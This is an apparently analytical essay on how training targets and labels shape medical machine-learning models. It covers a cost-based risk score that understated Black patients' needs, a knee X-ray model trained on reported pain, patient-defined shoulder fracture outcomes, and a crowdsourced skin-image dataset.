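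|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group the model ranked as highest-risk. The change made the model worse at identifying patients with high total costs, but hardly affected how well it identified those with high avoidable costs. Care management works mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home, so a hospital that wants to save money this way gains almost nothing from predicting total cost.

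The 26.7% is well below the simulation's 46.5%, the figure people usually quote. The simulation used illnesses already in the records, whereas a real model has to predict them.

The developer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country after the researchers contacted it. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the inputs and training method but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to keep working together, with the researchers unpaid, to improve a later version of the product.

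### Who could have objected

The developer chose the target, and hospitals accepted it when they bought the product. Doctors saw the results only after the model had scored their patients. The 2019 paper describes no role for patients in this process.

Buyers may not have known that they were accepting cost as a measure of need. In the *Playbook*'s worked example, a manager says the tool predicts "risk", and only the developer's promotional material shows that this means next year's costs. An analyst told Fierce Healthcare that clinicians should take part in buying such technology. Their involvement would help only if someone told them what the tool predicts.

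*No computation without representation* (2020) argues that a more diverse team might have noticed the problem during design. This is plausible, but researchers had known for at least two decades, and had published, that American healthcare spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. A nurse who arranged care for these patients, or a patient who kept missing appointments for lack of transport, could have explained why a low bill does not always mean good health. But even a diverse team might well miss the problem if asked only how to predict cost more accurately.

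The *Playbook* describes two better arrangements. One health plan formed a committee of providers, employers, policymakers and patients to write a framework for using and buying algorithms. At an academic medical centre, emergency doctors and experienced nurses first defined the target by listing the urgent conditions they would not want to miss. Other doctors and data scientists then turned the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes that they could find in the records. When they checked the existing triage tool against this list, they found that it caught critical conditions much better in white patients than in Black patients.

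### When cost is the right target

UnitedHealth replied to the study that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This is true, and for some uses, predicting cost is enough. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers explicitly want to find expensive patients to reduce spending. An insurer setting next year's budget also needs to know what it will pay, including the effects of poor access. The same prediction misleads a hospital that uses it to decide who is ill enough for extra help.

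A more difficult objection is that every substitute for cost also depends on access to care. A patient has to see a doctor before a chronic condition appears in the records, so a count of conditions reflects access as well as need. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), for example, a model trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes underestimated the risk of having the disease in every group, and the error was especially large for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

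The *Playbook* concedes the point but maintains that its health measures are far less biased than cost. That seems right for this case. If Black patients were also less likely to have their illnesses diagnosed, the true gap at equal scores was larger than 26.3%, so the objection strengthens the finding against using cost. But it is also a reason not to treat chronic conditions as the definitive measure of need. Blood tests are more objective, but results exist only for patients who came in for a test.

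One organisation that worked with the *Playbook* team found a partial solution. It wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes, but many of its patients had never had the relevant blood test. The usual method would have treated these untested patients as healthy. The organisation trained a model only on patients with a test result, used it to estimate risk for everyone else, and planned to send home testing kits to those at highest risk. Early results suggested that this highest-risk group was disproportionately made up of patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods. This approach costs more than reusing old records, but it can find illness missing from those records.

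### Target choice since 2019

Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, soon found the same problem in a nationally representative American survey. They kept cost as the target and used statistical corrections to reduce the health gap between the Black and white patients whom the model ranked highest. By 2021 the *Playbook* team had worked with dozens of organisations and found that a badly chosen target was a far more common cause of bias than unrepresentative training data.

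*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) examined what to do when a developer cannot replace the target. It trained two models to predict cost, one with demographics and past spending among its inputs and one with only current health. It then tested how well each model predicted which patients would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. The paper argues that extra inputs can make a model worse at finding need when the label is biased. The formula suggests that this happens because past spending helps to predict cost partly by revealing access to care.

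*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for comparing targets before a team commits to one. The method was tested on the same three targets as the 2019 study and needed records from only 1,024 patients. This could make the comparison feasible for small hospitals, although they would still have to come up with the targets to compare.

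The actuarial profession, which had judged these tools by how well they predicted costs, has also addressed bias. The American Academy of Actuaries' *A Foundational Study of Algorithmic Bias* (2025) says that the academy's members have a crucial role in finding and reducing bias, which it traces to the underlying data. In the 2019 case, though, the payments were recorded correctly, and the mistake was to treat them as a measure of need.

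New York's financial and health regulators reacted in October 2019 by telling UnitedHealth to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or to stop using it. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that bans health organisations receiving federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. HHS cited the 2019 study when explaining the rule. A court later struck down some other provisions of the wider regulation, but a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register confirmed that most of it remained in force.

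The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* also requires organisations to look for tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or similar characteristics. Impact Pro would have qualified because it used age and sex. But a hospital that examined only those inputs could still have overlooked that the tool was designed to predict cost.

In July 2026, HHS removed liability for "disparate impact" from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than another, as a cost target can do even if nobody intends it. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) points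 out that individuals already could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so the change mainly removes a way for the government to act. The change does not repeal the 2024 rule or bind the states. In its letter to UnitedHealth, New York had called the model's results unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not".

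## Knee X-rays: the radiologist's grade or the patient's pain

Knee X-ray models usually learn to reproduce the grade a radiologist gives the joint. In 2021, Pierson, Cutler, Obermeyer (who also led the study of medical costs) and colleagues described a model in *Nature Medicine* that instead predicts how much pain the patient reports.

Black patients with osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints, report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same grade. The grade might not reflect some of the damage inside the knee, or the extra pain might come from outside it, for example from stress. Surgery and physiotherapy treat the knee itself, so a doctor who wrongly blames stress may not offer them.

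### The Kellgren–Lawrence grade

The standard scale comes from Kellgren and Lawrence (1957), in *Radiological Assessment of Osteo-Arthrosis*. It has five grades.

| Grade | What the X-ray shows |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs of osteoarthritis |
| 1 | Possible bone spurs, doubtful narrowing of the gap between the bones |
| 2 | Definite spurs, possible narrowing |
| 3 | Several moderate spurs, definite narrowing, some hardening of the bone, possible deformity |
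| 4 | Large spurs, marked narrowing, severe hardening, definite deformity |

Doctors count a knee as having osteoarthritis at grade 2 or higher on the Kellgren and Lawrence scale. According to Radiopaedia's *Kellgren and Lawrence system for classification of osteoarthritis*, the World Health Organization accepted the scale in 1961 for epidemiological studies, which count disease across populations. The grades describe the bones and the space between them, not pain.

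Kellgren and Lawrence developed the scale in white British populations. On the radio programme Science Friday, Obermeyer described the patients this knowledge came from as largely white and male, and living in Lancashire around 1950.

Several American insurers now approve a knee replacement only at grade 3 or 4 on the scale, according to *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America. But Montgomery, Kyriakos and colleagues (2024) note in *Is the Interpretation of Radiographic Knee Arthritis Consistent* that doctors seldom use a formal scale in daily practice and tend to write "mild", "moderate" or "severe" without a clear definition.

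### A network trained on reported pain

X-rays paired with the patient's account of pain are much harder to find than X-rays with a radiologist's report, according to National Academies slides on the project. Pierson and colleagues found such pairs in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study funded by the US National Institutes of Health. It followed people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Radiologists graded the X-rays. Participants answered questions about each knee, such as how much it hurt to fully straighten the knee, and their answers produced a score from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (no pain).

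The team had usable data on 4,172 people. It trained the network on 2,877 of them and set aside the other 1,295 until it had settled every detail of the training. It divided the data by person, not by image, so that the network could not do well in the test by recognising a knee it had already seen.

The network received only the X-ray. During training it tried to minimise

(P − P̂)² + λ Σ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²

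Here P is the pain score the patient reported and P̂ is the network's prediction. The C terms are 19 features that radiologists recorded, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, and λ sets their weight. The radiologists' categories therefore still influenced what the network learned, although its main target was pain.

To measure the racial gap, the researchers fitted this equation to the people they had set aside:

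pain score = a + b × (patient is Black) + c × severity

The number b is the difference in pain between Black patients and all others (97% of them white) at the same severity. The researchers fitted the equation first without a severity measure, then with the radiologist's grade, and finally with the network's prediction. They did the same for patients with lower incomes and those without a college degree.

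| Gap in pain score | No severity measure | Same grade | Same predicted pain | Explained by grade | Explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The estimate of 43% has a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 56%, entirely above the grade's interval of 3% to 16%. The network's finer scale was not the reason, because when the researchers sorted its predictions into five groups of the same sizes as the five grades, the predictions still explained 4.5 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. The two methods put a knee in the same group only 49% of the time.

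Individual pain remained hard to predict. The network explained 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade. But the network did better than the grade within every racial, income and education group, and the grade added no significant information about pain beyond the network's prediction. The X-rays evidently contained information about pain that the grade left out.

Nobody knows what that information is. The features radiologists had recorded accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, and adjusting for them did not weaken the link between predicted and reported pain. MRI scans, which are more detailed, did not help the radiologists either. Among the 22% of observations that included one, the radiologists' readings of the scan explained 2% of the racial gap, while the network explained 52%.

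### Training without Black patients

Pierson and colleagues suspected that the network did well because it had learned from a diverse group of patients, about 17% of whom were Black. To test this, they retrained it without any Black patients and compared it with five networks trained on mixed groups of the same size. The networks trained on mixed groups predicted pain better. On average, they explained 4.9 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did, compared with 2.3 times for the network trained without Black patients. The researchers got similar results when they left out patients with lower incomes or less education.

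This experiment also helps with a serious problem that the main result leaves open. Because a network can often tell a patient's race from an X-ray, a pain model could learn that Black patients report more pain and predict more pain for them whatever their knees look like. Yi, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Knee Imaging Biomarkers for Sex and Race*, trained a network to separate white from non-white participants in the Osteoarthritis Initiative. It reached an AUC of 0.98, and 0.79 on 150 images from two other centres. Radiologists cannot reliably make this distinction.

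Pierson and colleagues anticipated this objection and reported that their network still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education. This shows that the network had learned more than race, but race could still have helped close the gap. If a network lowered every Black patient's predicted score by four points, it would still rank Black patients correctly among themselves, so a test within the group would not detect the change. But each Black patient would share a predicted score with white patients whose knees look four points worse, and the racial gap in pain at equal scores would shrink by about four points.

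The network trained without Black patients could not learn from them to use race as a shortcut, but it still explained roughly a fifth of the gap. That is probably the safest estimate of how much of the gap comes from the knee. The rest of the 43% may come from painful features that are more common in Black patients, as the researchers believe, or partly from the network recognising race.

### Who would qualify for surgery

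In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, Black patients had lower odds of having had knee surgery than other patients (odds ratio 0.78) and more than twice the odds of taking opioids. Under the existing approach, a knee qualified for surgery if the patient reported severe pain and the X-ray was grade 3 or 4. Pierson and colleagues simulated replacing the grade with the network's prediction, while keeping the number of knees classed as severely damaged the same.

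The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. The share with severe pain that did not qualify fell from 51% to 40%. For patients with lower incomes, the share that qualified rose less, from 10% to 13%. Because the total number of knees classed as severely damaged was fixed, each knee that entered the category displaced another, so some patients who qualify today would no longer do so.

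Pierson and colleagues call this analysis speculative because they had no record of how surgeons and patients actually decided. The reasoning also has a gap, since a model that predicts how much a knee hurts now does not predict how much it will hurt after an operation. The researchers answer that knee replacement is known to relieve pain, and that no trial has specifically shown that the benefit depends on how the X-ray looks. That is a fair criticism of insurers who insist on grade 3 or 4, but it does not show that patients with a low grade and a high predicted pain score would benefit.

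A model for choosing surgical patients should arguably predict who will improve. *Preoperatively predicting failure to achieve the minimum clinically important difference* (2025) did this for knee replacement at one academic medical centre and found no racial difference in who improved. But such data cover only people who had the operation, and probably include few patients whom insurers turned away because of a low grade. It would take a trial to find out whether those patients would benefit.

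This limits what the project has achieved for fairness so far, since remedying a disparity still depends on treatment that works. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022), a philosophical paper, uses the project as a case study because Pierson and colleagues built their model to remedy a disparity as well as detect it.

### Causes outside the knee

Leskovec, one of the researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) that "the pain is, in fact, in the knee, not somewhere else". The National Academies slides contain the same reasoning, that if an image of the knee predicts pain, the pain must be in the knee.

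This goes too far, because the network's predictions left more than half of the racial gap in pain unexplained, along with 84% of the variation between individual pain scores. *Smartphone-Based Physical Performance and Multidimensional Determinants of Self-Reported Knee Pain* (2026) examined 852 older people in Hong Kong and found that mental health, sleep and surroundings all helped to predict knee pain, with no single factor dominant. An X-ray can also reflect things other than knee damage, such as body weight. Pierson and colleagues checked for this and found that their network predicted pain better than the radiologist's grade within each weight group.

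The line between causes of pain inside the knee and causes outside it is not always clear. A physically demanding job is outside the knee, but it may well damage the joint. In a 2020 paper, Cutler, Meara and Stewart studied why less educated Americans report more knee pain. They found that physically demanding jobs were associated with pain mainly in people with obesity, and that psychological traits and access to medical care explained little.

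Differences between scanners and hospitals could also cause errors. If one clinic has both an unusual X-ray machine and patients in more pain, a network can learn to predict pain by recognising the machine. Pierson and colleagues therefore trained the network on four of the Initiative's five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average it explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade, so the result weakened but did not disappear. But all five sites belonged to one research project, and images from an ordinary hospital may differ more.

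### Work since 2021

Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) nearly reproduced the pain prediction result in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*. They used the same participants but cropped each image to a square around a single joint, partly to remove marks that could identify the clinic. Their network explained 14% of the variation in pain, compared with 16% in the original study, so most of the predictive information seems to lie in or near the joint.

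Their other results are less impressive than they first appear. The network identified 56% of the painful knees that radiologists had graded 0, but Hill and colleagues do not report how many painless grade 0 knees it flagged. It was 96% accurate at predicting whether a knee scored below 50, but few knees did, and it identified only 4 of those 472.

Members of the same group later warned that networks trained on these X-rays can learn patterns unrelated to the disease (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*). They argue that researchers need to prepare the images carefully.

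Hill and colleagues did not examine the racial gap. Pierson and colleagues said in 2021 that the result on that gap needed testing on patients outside the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and this still appears not to have been done. *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset* (2024) describes a separate collection that might make such a test possible.

Developers continue to build models that predict the grade, including *Knee-xRAI* (2026) and a commercial tool called RBknee. RSNA reports on a study in which 11 doctors graded 225 X-rays from three European hospitals, and using RBknee raised their agreement from moderate to strong. The software filled in its suggested grade in advance, and the researchers noted that accepting it was the easiest option for the doctors. Greater agreement could make insurers' decisions more consistent, but it cannot add the information about pain that the grade leaves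 out.

### Patient reports as ground truth

A common objection to using patients' answers as labels is that they are subjective. Two people with the same pain may choose different answers, and one person may answer differently from week to week. Hill and colleagues note that an individual's score has to change by at least 20 points for anyone to be confident the change is real. The racial gap is only about half that size.

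As with medical costs, averaging over many patients reduces random error but not a consistent difference in how groups use the pain scale. The race shortcut could hide such a difference. But among patients with the same pain at the start, those predicted to have worse pain were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits, which would be surprising if the network had learned only how people fill in forms.

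The radiologist's grade is also a judgement, and radiologists often disagree on it. Having doctors estimate the pain would not help, because earlier research has found racial and economic bias in how observers judge other people's pain. A patient's report is the most direct evidence of pain, unlike medical cost, which was a poor substitute for need.

Using those reports did not give patients a say in the project. They answered a questionnaire for a general study of osteoarthritis, and researchers later used their answers as the model's target. The 2021 paper describes no role for patients in choosing that target, the questionnaire or the simulated rule for surgery. In Delgado's terms, this was not even consultation, because nobody asked the participants what they wanted the model to do.

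Researchers also decided which scores counted as severe pain. Pierson and colleagues followed an earlier study in using 86.1 or lower, which included 38% of the knees in their test. Hill and colleagues called scores in that range "symptomatic" and used "severe" only for scores below 50, which included about 4% of the knees in their test. Patients supplied every score but did not decide how much pain was severe. Patients with shoulder fractures did help make a similar kind of decision.

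## Shoulder fractures: patients help define treatment success

A proximal humerus fracture is a break at the top of the upper arm bone. It is common in older people, and doctors vary widely in how they treat it. To compare treatments, they need to know how patients fare afterwards. Questionnaires about pain and function are the standard way to find out, but only about half of orthopaedic practices in the United States collect them. In *Using artificial intelligence to develop a measure of orthopaedic treatment success*, Floyd, Almeldien and colleagues (2025) tried to get this information from the notes that doctors write after each visit. They first needed a definition of success, and they asked patients to help develop it.

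### Four outcome states

Floyd led three sessions with a panel of members from the University of South Carolina's Patient Engagement Studio, which trains patients to advise researchers. *Assessing Physician and Patient Agreement* (Floyd, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of the same notes, describes the panel as five patients who had each injured a joint such as the shoulder, wrist or ankle. The patients and researchers wrote a label scheme with four outcome states and a list of signs to look for in the notes.

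| State | Definition | Typical signs in a note |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The patient can do what they want to do, moves the arm well enough and has little or no pain | No major complaints; follow-up only as needed |
| Improvement | Pain or stiffness still gets in the way, but it is easing and the treatment stays the same | Healing on the X-ray; return in two to six weeks |
| Deterioration | Pain or stiffness gets in the way more and more, and the doctor may change the treatment | A worse X-ray; return in two to six weeks |
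| Failure | The patient has severe pain or limitations and needs further care for the fracture | Repeated injections or surgery; complications |

The definition of success is realistic for this injury because it can include patients who never regain full movement, provided their remaining problems neither need treatment nor keep them from living the life they want. Floyd and colleagues do not report which parts of the wording came from the patients.

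Some of the signs overlap. Good progress with the current treatment is a sign of success, while ongoing treatment with monitoring is a sign of improvement. The label for a patient who is recovering well could therefore depend on whether the doctor booked another appointment.

### One resident per note

The team took one note per patient, from the visit closest to a year after the injury. Most patients had their last visit much earlier, so the notes were written an average of 135 days after the first one. Four residents (doctors training in orthopaedics) had an hour's instruction in the definitions and then labelled the notes. The chair of the orthopaedics department made the final decision when residents disagreed or asked for an expert's view.

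Residents could disagree on only a small share of the notes. The four residents labelled 268 notes each, giving 1,072 readings for a sample of 1,000 notes, so at most 72 notes had more than one reader. For nearly all the others, the ground truth is one resident's label.

Residents who read the same notes agreed 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.68). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 52% of the notes. That rate is plausible for two categories of similar size but high for four, so the team probably calculated agreement after merging some of the states. If so, the residents agreed on the original four states at most 75% of the time, and probably less.

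### Three states become failure

The team merged improvement, deterioration and failure into one category, also called failure. After the team removed unsuitable notes, such as those of patients who had broken both shoulders, 868 remained, of which 465 were labelled success and 403 failure.

A hypothetical patient broke a shoulder in a fall four months ago. The bone is healing, and the patient can dress and cook, but lifting a pan still causes moderate pain, though less than it did a month ago. The doctor continues the same physiotherapy and suggests another visit in six weeks. The scheme that patients helped to write counts this as improvement, but the training data labels it as failure, the same label given to a patient who needs another operation and has lost part of the bone to tissue death. If the first patient soon feels well and skips the next visit, the label remains failure.

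Clinical trials of this fracture avoid the problem by measuring every patient at fixed times. *Early versus delayed mobilisation for non-surgically treated proximal humerus fractures* combines trials that measured function and pain at three, six and twelve months, so a slow recovery still counts as a recovery.

Floyd and colleagues give two reasons for the merger. One is that notes in all three states described lingering problems that needed more care. This fits the definitions, but needing care after four months does not mean the treatment has failed.

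The other reason is class imbalance, which can let a model score well overall while doing poorly on the smaller categories. Success alone made up 54% of the notes, so adding improvement to it would have made the two groups less equal. The most even split grouped recovering patients with the failures, regardless of how a doctor or patient would have classified them.

The companion study applied the same merger to 100 notes, 25 from each of the four states, producing groups of 25 and 75. Balance therefore cannot have been the reason for the merger, and the researchers cited only the lingering problems. In a 2024 preprint of that study, *Physician and Patient Perspectives on Treatment Success Captured in Clinical Progress Notes*, Floyd, Sutton and colleagues called both improvement and deterioration "Partial Treatment Success" in the same passage that assigned them to failure. The published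 version drops the phrase, which was a reasonable description of improvement but an odd one for deterioration.

The merger matters because the researchers' plans include comparing treatments and measuring the quality of care. In their data, 56% of the patients who had surgery are labeled "failure", compared with 44% of the others. Surgery may have worked less well, surgeons may have operated on the worst fractures, or surgical patients may have been recovering normally but more slowly and with more check-ups. The original four labels would help distinguish these explanations.

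### What the 87% measures

The team compared nine models. The best was Bio-ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text and hospital notes. It had an AUC of 0.87, a measure of how well it ranks success notes above failure notes. The paper's abstract reports this as "87% accuracy", but AUC is not the share of notes the model labels correctly.

The model correctly identified 80% of the success notes and 74% of the failure notes, which works out to about 77% of all notes, compared with 54% for a model that always predicted success. A simpler model that used word frequencies had an AUC of 0.84, so much of the useful information may be in stock phrases.

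These scores measure how well the model reproduces the merged labels, not whether the patients felt they had recovered. Floyd and colleagues plan to check that with questionnaires or by following up patients. In the knee study, patients rated their own pain, whereas here a resident interpreted a doctor's notes on what the patient had said.

Bio-ClinicalBERT also read only the last 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each note. The researchers chose the end because it usually contained the most relevant information about symptoms and further treatment. But these notes normally open with the patient's story and close with the doctor's assessment and plan. The average note had almost 5,000 characters, probably more than twice what the model could read, so the model often missed the patient's story.

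### Whether patients had a say in the merger

Floyd and colleagues write that the panel and the research team defined the four states together. They do not mention patients when they describe the merger, and they do not say who decided on it. They acknowledge that they "ultimately used the physician perspective" for the labels and say that future work will explore how to include the patients' perspective.

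The main paper's author affiliations do not include the Patient Engagement Studio. The journal version of *Assessing Physician and Patient Agreement* has two co-authors from the Studio and credits them with helping to analyse the data. They presumably knew about the merger in that study, but they may not have had a say in it.

The researchers may have wanted two categories from the start. The summary of their grant from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), *The Development of an EHR-based Measure of Orthopaedic Treatment Success* (2022), already proposed using language models to identify patients who "experience treatment success or failure". The papers do not give the dates of the patient sessions, so it is unclear whether the panel met before or after the team settled on this aim.

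It is also unclear what threshold patients would have set for success. In the companion study, two patients from the Studio labelled the 100 notes. The doctors had labelled 25 notes as successes, but 14 of those were failures in the final patient labels. Kappa between doctors and patients was 0.32, and positive agreement on success was 0.50. Floyd and colleagues suggest that patients had a stricter definition of success.

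The evidence for this is weak. One patient labelled 19 notes as successes and the other labelled 35, so one was stricter than the doctors and the other more lenient. The Studio's programme manager settled their disagreements. For 24 notes, only one of the two patients had chosen success, and the manager labelled 20 of those as failures. If the manager had ruled the other way, patients would have looked more lenient than doctors.

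The merger also makes the disagreement harder to interpret. A patient who chose "improvement" for a note the doctors had called a success counts as having called it a failure. Some of the 14 disputed notes may therefore reflect a small difference of opinion. Floyd and colleagues do not report which of the three states the patients chose.

### Ways to keep four states

The team could have handled the imbalance by giving mistakes on rare states more weight during training. A common formula for the weight is

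w = N / (K × n)

where N is the total number of notes, K is the number of states and n is the number of notes in the state. For success, this gives 868 / (4 × 465), or 0.47. Floyd and colleagues do not publish the counts for the other states, but if 100 notes were labelled deterioration, each would have a weight of 2.17. A mistake on one of them would count almost five times as much as a mistake on a success note. This discourages the model from ignoring rare states, but it also amplifies any wrong label, and most of these labels came from a single resident.

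An ordinal model uses the fact that the states have an order. It gives each note one score, s, which is higher the worse the patient is doing, and learns three cut-off points between the four states:

P(worse than state k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − θₖ))

Here θₖ is the cut-off between state k and the next one down. The model learns the score from all 868 notes, so it can handle rare states better than a model that learns each state separately. It needs only two more cut-offs than a model with two categories. Its weakness is that the four states may not form a single scale, because deterioration describes a direction of change. A patient whose mild pain is getting worse may still be better off than one whose severe pain is easing.

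Neither method solves the problem of small test sets. The team set aside 10% of the notes for each test, or about 87, and only about 40 came from the three merged states. With an average of 13 notes per state, one more mistake would lower a state's score by almost eight percentage points. The team repeated the test with ten different splits, which makes the average steadier but adds no new patients. Floyd and colleagues also note that more categories could lower agreement between annotators.

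A model with two categories is therefore defensible for a small feasibility study. But the residents had already assigned the four labels, so the team could have reported the model's accuracy for each one with almost no extra work. A similar check on chest X-rays showed that a model was missing collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. The team could also have called the second category "still needs care", which describes the three states it combines more accurately than "failure".

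### The charge of token participation

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which organisations use people's involvement to make a project look more democratic than it is. They distinguish three forms of participation. In participation as work, people supply data or labour, often without knowing it or being paid. In participation as consultation, organisations involve people briefly. In participation as justice, organisations and participants form a long-term partnership that benefits both.

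The fracture project combined two kinds of participation. The 868 patients whose notes trained the model supplied the data, which *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* calls passive participation. The panel's three sessions were closer to consultation, although writing definitions jointly gives people more influence than asking for their opinions.

Sloane and colleagues write that when a city requires workshops before it grants a permit, developers may hold them and ignore what residents say, using the workshops to legitimize a plan that others have already made. *Power to the People?* (2022) adds that American companies adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office products, which did not have to benefit the people who took part.

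Later critics have focused on when people participate. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites research showing that most participation happens after the core design decisions. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that people who join once the objectives and datasets are fixed have little power to change them. The fracture panel helped to write the definitions before the residents applied them, but the team still merged three of the four categories into one when preparing the data for training. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a survey of 131 projects, found that people most often take part in problem formulation, evaluation and governance, and less often in developing or training the model. Helping to write a label scheme gives people little lasting influence if the team can later change it without consulting them.

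Nothing suggests that Floyd and colleagues used the panel only for appearance, and they are open about relying on doctors for the labels. But they call their measure "highly flexible and responsive to each individual patient's treatment goals", which is hard to reconcile with a label that counts a steadily recovering patient as a failure. Readers who know that patients helped to define success could easily assume that patients also approved the final categories.

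Even limited participation can change what researchers measure, and this is the best reply to the critics. The panel's definition of success survived the merger. Health systems without questionnaires have mostly had to judge orthopaedic care by deaths and surgical complications. The new definition does not count treatment as successful if the bone heals perfectly but the patient cannot return to work.

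Patient involvement is more established in rheumatology. Since 2002, patients have attended the OMERACT conferences, where specialists agree on what trials of rheumatic diseases should measure. Kirwan and de Wit (2011), in *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT*, credit the patients with drawing attention to fatigue, which is now a standard outcome in trials of rheumatoid arthritis. Both took part in the conferences, so theirs is an insiders' account. The patients also had more power than the fracture panel. *Practical guidance for engaging patients in health research* notes that OMERACT patients have full voting rights at the meetings.

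Patients with less power have had mixed results. Thompson, Bartle and colleagues (2025), in *Public and Patient Involvement in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Healthcare Research*, evaluated AI-Multiply, a British project on people with several long-term conditions. Patients wanted the models to predict quality of life, periods of wellness and independence, but the health records contained none of these, and the researchers focused on outcomes such as hospital admissions and deaths. The patients influenced other parts of the work, and one researcher said they had prompted new ideas about how to use the machine-learning tools. Another contributor felt the researchers listened but was unsure whether they had acted on the suggestions.

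Short consultations can still be worthwhile. *A Systematic Review on Patient and Public Involvement in Research* found that two-thirds of the studies it reviewed on childhood communication difficulties limited involvement to consultation or the early phases. It argues that consulting many people is not necessarily less valuable than working closely with a few, because it can bring in a wider range of views. The fracture project's panel was small and apparently had no part in the decision to merge the categories, so that decision benefited from neither broad consultation nor close collaboration.

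Sloane and colleagues recommend that teams revisit their consultations and document them. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "participation ledger" that would record what participants contributed and how it affected the system. For the fracture labels, a short entry could have recorded who merged the states, when and why. Better still, the researchers could have held a fourth session and asked the five patients whether someone who is getting better belongs with the failures.

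## Skin images: contributors' own reports and dermatologists who disagree

Patient advisers helped define the fracture project's categories, but doctors assigned the labels that the model learned. In the Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN), members of the public supplied some of the labels. Ward, Li and colleagues (2024), from Google Research and Stanford, describe this open collection of 10,408 skin photographs in *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*. They wanted to reach people missing from clinic records, such as those who have not yet seen a doctor or cannot easily see one.

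### Recruitment through search adverts

The team began with 100 skin, hair and nail conditions and used Google's advertising tools to turn them into 3,000 search terms, from "rash pictures" to "plaque psoriasis on feet". From March 2023, adults in the United States who searched for one of these terms on a phone might see an advert inviting them to contribute. About 14% of those who saw it clicked, and 6% of those who clicked completed a submission. Eight months of advertising produced 5,033 contributions after the team removed spam, duplicates and unsafe images.

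Contributors uploaded one to three photographs and could then answer questions. About 80% said where the problem was, how long it had lasted and whether it was raised, flat, rough or filled with fluid. Only about half gave their age, sex, race or ethnicity, or said how their skin reacts to the sun. They chose their answers from menus the researchers had written.

Ten American dermatologists added the diagnoses. Three of them reviewed each of the first 750 submissions that came with health and demographic information, and one reviewed each of the others. They listed which of 419 conditions could explain the photographs and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. They also estimated the contributor's skin type. Two trained annotators with no clinical background, one in the United States and one in India, labelled skin tone.

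The dermatologists could suggest a diagnosis for 93% of submissions with ten self-reported answers and three reviewers, but for only 59% of those with no answers and one reviewer. The contributors' answers probably helped, but this comparison can't separate their effect from that of the two extra reviewers. The number of answers correlated only weakly with the dermatologists' confidence (0.15).

### Rashes instead of tumours

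The table shows the percentage of each collection that falls into each of five groups of conditions. The SCIN figures cover the 2,835 contributions that received one of the 419 labels.

| Collection | Eruptions (rashes) | Infections | Contact dermatitis | Benign growths | Cancers and possible pre-cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIN | 56.4 | 21.9 | 10.5 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 54.6 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 |
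| DDI | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0 | 66.0 | 26.7 |
| HAM10000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80.2 | 19.8 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 | 79.2 |

Most of the older collections exist to help detect skin cancer, so they contain few images of other conditions. In SCIN, by contrast, 54% of the problems with a reported duration had started within the past week. The mix of conditions matters because a model can do badly on patients whose conditions differ from those in its training data. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) identified this mismatch as a bigger source of error than image quality when models move from clinicians' photographs to patients' own.

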